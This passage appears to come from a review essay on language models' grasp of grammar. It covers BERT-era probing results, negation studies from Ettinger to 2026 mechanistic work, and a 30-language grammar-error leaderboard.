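BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the database, or 58% with its variants included. English is the only language in 69% of the articles. The review therefore mostly shows how BERT-like models handle English, and Bowman's caution about old models applies to it too.

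The average BLiMP score in the review is 72%, whereas GPT-2 scored 81.5% in 2019. Many of the models behind the medians must be weaker than GPT-2, so the medians probably understate what current models can do. The review finds that masked models score about 9 points higher than left-to-right ones, after accounting for the amount of training data. That comparison only covers models up to about a billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, because researchers had tested only left-to-right models beyond those sizes.

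Of the methods in the database, 81% are observational, meaning that the researchers measured something without changing the model. Such methods work well enough for finding weaknesses but are much less suited to explaining them. This is one reason why Graichen and colleagues could not combine the studies of internal mechanisms into an account of how models process syntax.

Researchers also disagree about the categories. The review groups negation and negative polarity items together as one kind of syntax, while Holmes puts negation under reasoning and negative polarity items under semantics. The −9 points for the review's joint category are hard to interpret because the category combines two different abilities. A model could learn from word patterns which words allow "ever", and so reject "The truck has ever tipped over". It could still fail to reject "A robin is not a bird", which depends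 on how "not" affects the truth of a sentence.

Islands raise a similar problem. The review counts them as part of the syntax-semantics interface, but many linguists treat them as restrictions on sentence structure. If the review counted islands as formal phenomena instead, models would no longer look uniformly strong on formal phenomena.

### Negation, from BERT to current models

Negation is a good weakness to follow over time, because researchers have tested it in almost every generation of models. Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, took her sentences from a 1983 experiment on people by Ira Fischler and colleagues:

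| Beginning | True ending | False ending |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a … | bird | tree |
| A robin is not a … | tree | bird |

Fischler's team measured the N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word, which reflects how well the word fits its context. Even after "not", the response suggested that people found "bird" more expected than "tree". Such fast reactions can differ from the answers people give when they have time to think. Ettinger chose the sentences because of this difference, since a model that relies on simple word associations should do poorly on them.

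She built 72 of these sentences and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to the two endings, because "A robin is not a" has too many true endings to score BERT on guessing the right word. BERT was very good at linking robins with birds in the sentences without "not". But it took so little account of "not" that she wrote that it "fails completely to show generalizable understanding of negation".

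The sentences are odd, partly because of how the test was designed. Hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree", so a model that predicts text well is unlikely to give it a high probability. Ettinger therefore added 64 sentences from a later experiment, some of which sound natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is not very easy".

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recounts that Truong and colleagues tested GPT-3 and related models on six negation benchmarks in 2023. Larger models were no better than smaller ones, or were even less sensitive to negation, and only instruction tuning helped. The 2026 study also found that accuracy can change dramatically depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix, like "un-", or as the word "not".

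### Models that react to "not" but answer wrongly

A model can take account of "not" and still give the wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "mammal". The models ranked the right answer higher 92% to 97% of the time on the plain prompts, but only 45% to 58% of the time on the negated ones, about the same as guessing.

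The researchers then measured how far "not" moved the models towards the right answer:

D = log p(mammal) − log p(frog)

Suppose D is −4 for the plain prompt and −1 for the negated one. The model still prefers "frog", so it fails, but adding "not" has raised the probability of "mammal" relative to "frog" about 20-fold. D rose with negation for 95% to 98% of pairs. A test like the robin test, which records only which ending is more probable, misses this shift.

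To find out why the models failed, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%, though these figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best starting layer for each model. The experiment still shows that attention in the later layers was pushing the models towards answers like "frog". It shows this by changing the models' computation, which most studies in the review did not attempt.

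The newest large test, from October 2026, is *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026). They asked models questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid is a good answer to the second. They built the questions from six existing datasets, two of them about pictures, using rules to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected 17% of the pairs as faulty, mostly because "never" had changed the meaning. This left 105,048 pairs.

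The table covers only questions that a model had first answered correctly without the negation.

| Model | Repeated the same answer under negation | Changed answers that were the right kind of thing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | 71% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 98% |

When the models did change their answer, they nearly always named something suitable, such as another city. The larger Gemma model repeated itself much less than the smaller one, so size now seems to help, at least in this family.

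Negation probably causes less trouble in ordinary use than these rates suggest. "What is never the capital of India?" is a strange question, and a model might reasonably treat it as the user's mistake. The results are weaker evidence about sentences like "The scan showed no sign of infection", where negation is normal. Testing people on the same questions would show how much the wording matters.

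The pattern of errors is still informative. Models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident of the original answer, although knowing the answer ought to make it easier to avoid. Yoon and colleagues traced this mainly in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Negation has two main effects there:

- It weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer. In one of these heads, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed.
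- It activates neurons that favour a particular alternative, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which answer the model has to avoid.

The model therefore fails if the first effect is too weak, or if its most probable alternative is the answer that the question rules out. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to a competing shortcut in the later layers, whereas Yoon and colleagues find a limitation in the negation mechanism itself. Both may be right, since they used different prompts and mostly different models.

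Yoon and colleagues then used their diagnosis to train the Gemma model, requiring a bigger correction where it had been more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the training dataset and from 47% to 85% on the other five, while general ability hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well by this measure, but it taught the model to rely on stock replies. On the five other datasets, the model's most common answer in a category made up about 61% of its answers in that category, compared with 20% before training. BERT had likewise picked up a new shortcut after extra training on HANS.

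This is close to what Li hoped probing would do. Researchers found a weakness in models that people use, worked out much of the cause, and reduced it. But by late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had stronger models than the two in the table, and the stronger models may repeat themselves less.

### Grammatical errors in 30 languages

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a leaderboard, is the best source of evidence on newer models in more languages. It tested 53 models from 13 companies between March and July 2026. The grammar task is to detect whether a single sentence has any grammar or spelling issues. Each of the 30 languages has 100 sentences, half of them with an error. One Finnish sentence has *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*.

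Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences, aiming to trick models. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five fairly capable models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, misjudged it. The other two linguists then checked it, and about 83% of sentences passed. Burkert and colleagues mostly kept the hardest of these.

They score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

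MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of errors a model catches, FN the number it misses, TN the number of correct sentences it accepts, and FP the number it wrongly flags. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 78% of the errors and accepted 58% of the correct sentences. On 100 sentences, that makes 39 errors caught, 11 missed, 29 correct sentences accepted and 21 wrongly flagged:

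(39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) = 900 / 2,449 ≈ 0.37

Its actual average over the languages was 0.36. The median model scored −0.02.

The low scores show that models miss some of the same grammatical errors, often ones that native speakers also make in writing, but not that most models are bad at everyday grammar. The test sentences were chosen because they fooled models, so Bowman's warning about tests built from a model's own mistakes applies almost exactly. Burkert and colleagues also scored several models on sentences that linguists had written and checked but nobody had selected for difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 on these, compared with 0.36 on the original test, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, compared with 0.18.

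The models missed errors more often than they raised false alarms. Burkert and colleagues read this as a tendency to accept whatever is common in the training text. The wording of the question may also explain it, since answering "no" meant accepting the sentence. Huang and colleagues found that recent models lean towards "no" on plain yes-or-no questions, although their questions were about morals. Asking whether each sentence is correct, so that "yes" accepts it, would help to separate the two explanations.

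The grammar scores do not show which languages models know best, because the sentences and their difficulty differ by language. They also add nothing to the map by phenomenon, because the linguists did not sort the errors into shared categories. To compare languages, Burkert and colleagues use a second task. A model translates 100 English sentences into another language and back into English, and three language models judge how much of the meaning survived.

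On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores on the harder half of these sentences were 0.88 for German but 0.29 for Fijian. Scores correlated closely with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text (r = 0.86). Maltese was an exception, scoring 0.74 despite having very little web text. It is an official EU language, so models may have learned from professional translations.

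The gap is narrowing. Among models released from 2024 to mid-2026, the trend rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten languages with the least support and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the best-supported languages, which had less room to improve because they were already near the top of the scale. Translation tests more than grammar, so these results support the review's finding about languages but don't measure quite the same thing.

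### The map and the strongest models

Of the review's findings about where models are weak, those on differences between languages remain the most accurate. "Insensitive to negation" no longer describes current models well, since most of them react to "not", but recent models still often answer unusual questions incorrectly.

The English weaknesses in areas such as binding, quantifiers and islands have probably shrunk a great deal. In Tang and Qu's sample of BLiMP pairs, recent chat models agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time. The six categories with medians below 75% make up 40 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms. If the sample has the same mix of paradigms as the full set, a model that scores 94% overall must average at least 90% across those six categories, even if all its errors fall in them.

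Quantifiers account for only 4 of the 67 paradigms, so a model could fail every pair about phrases like "at most six" and still score 94% overall.
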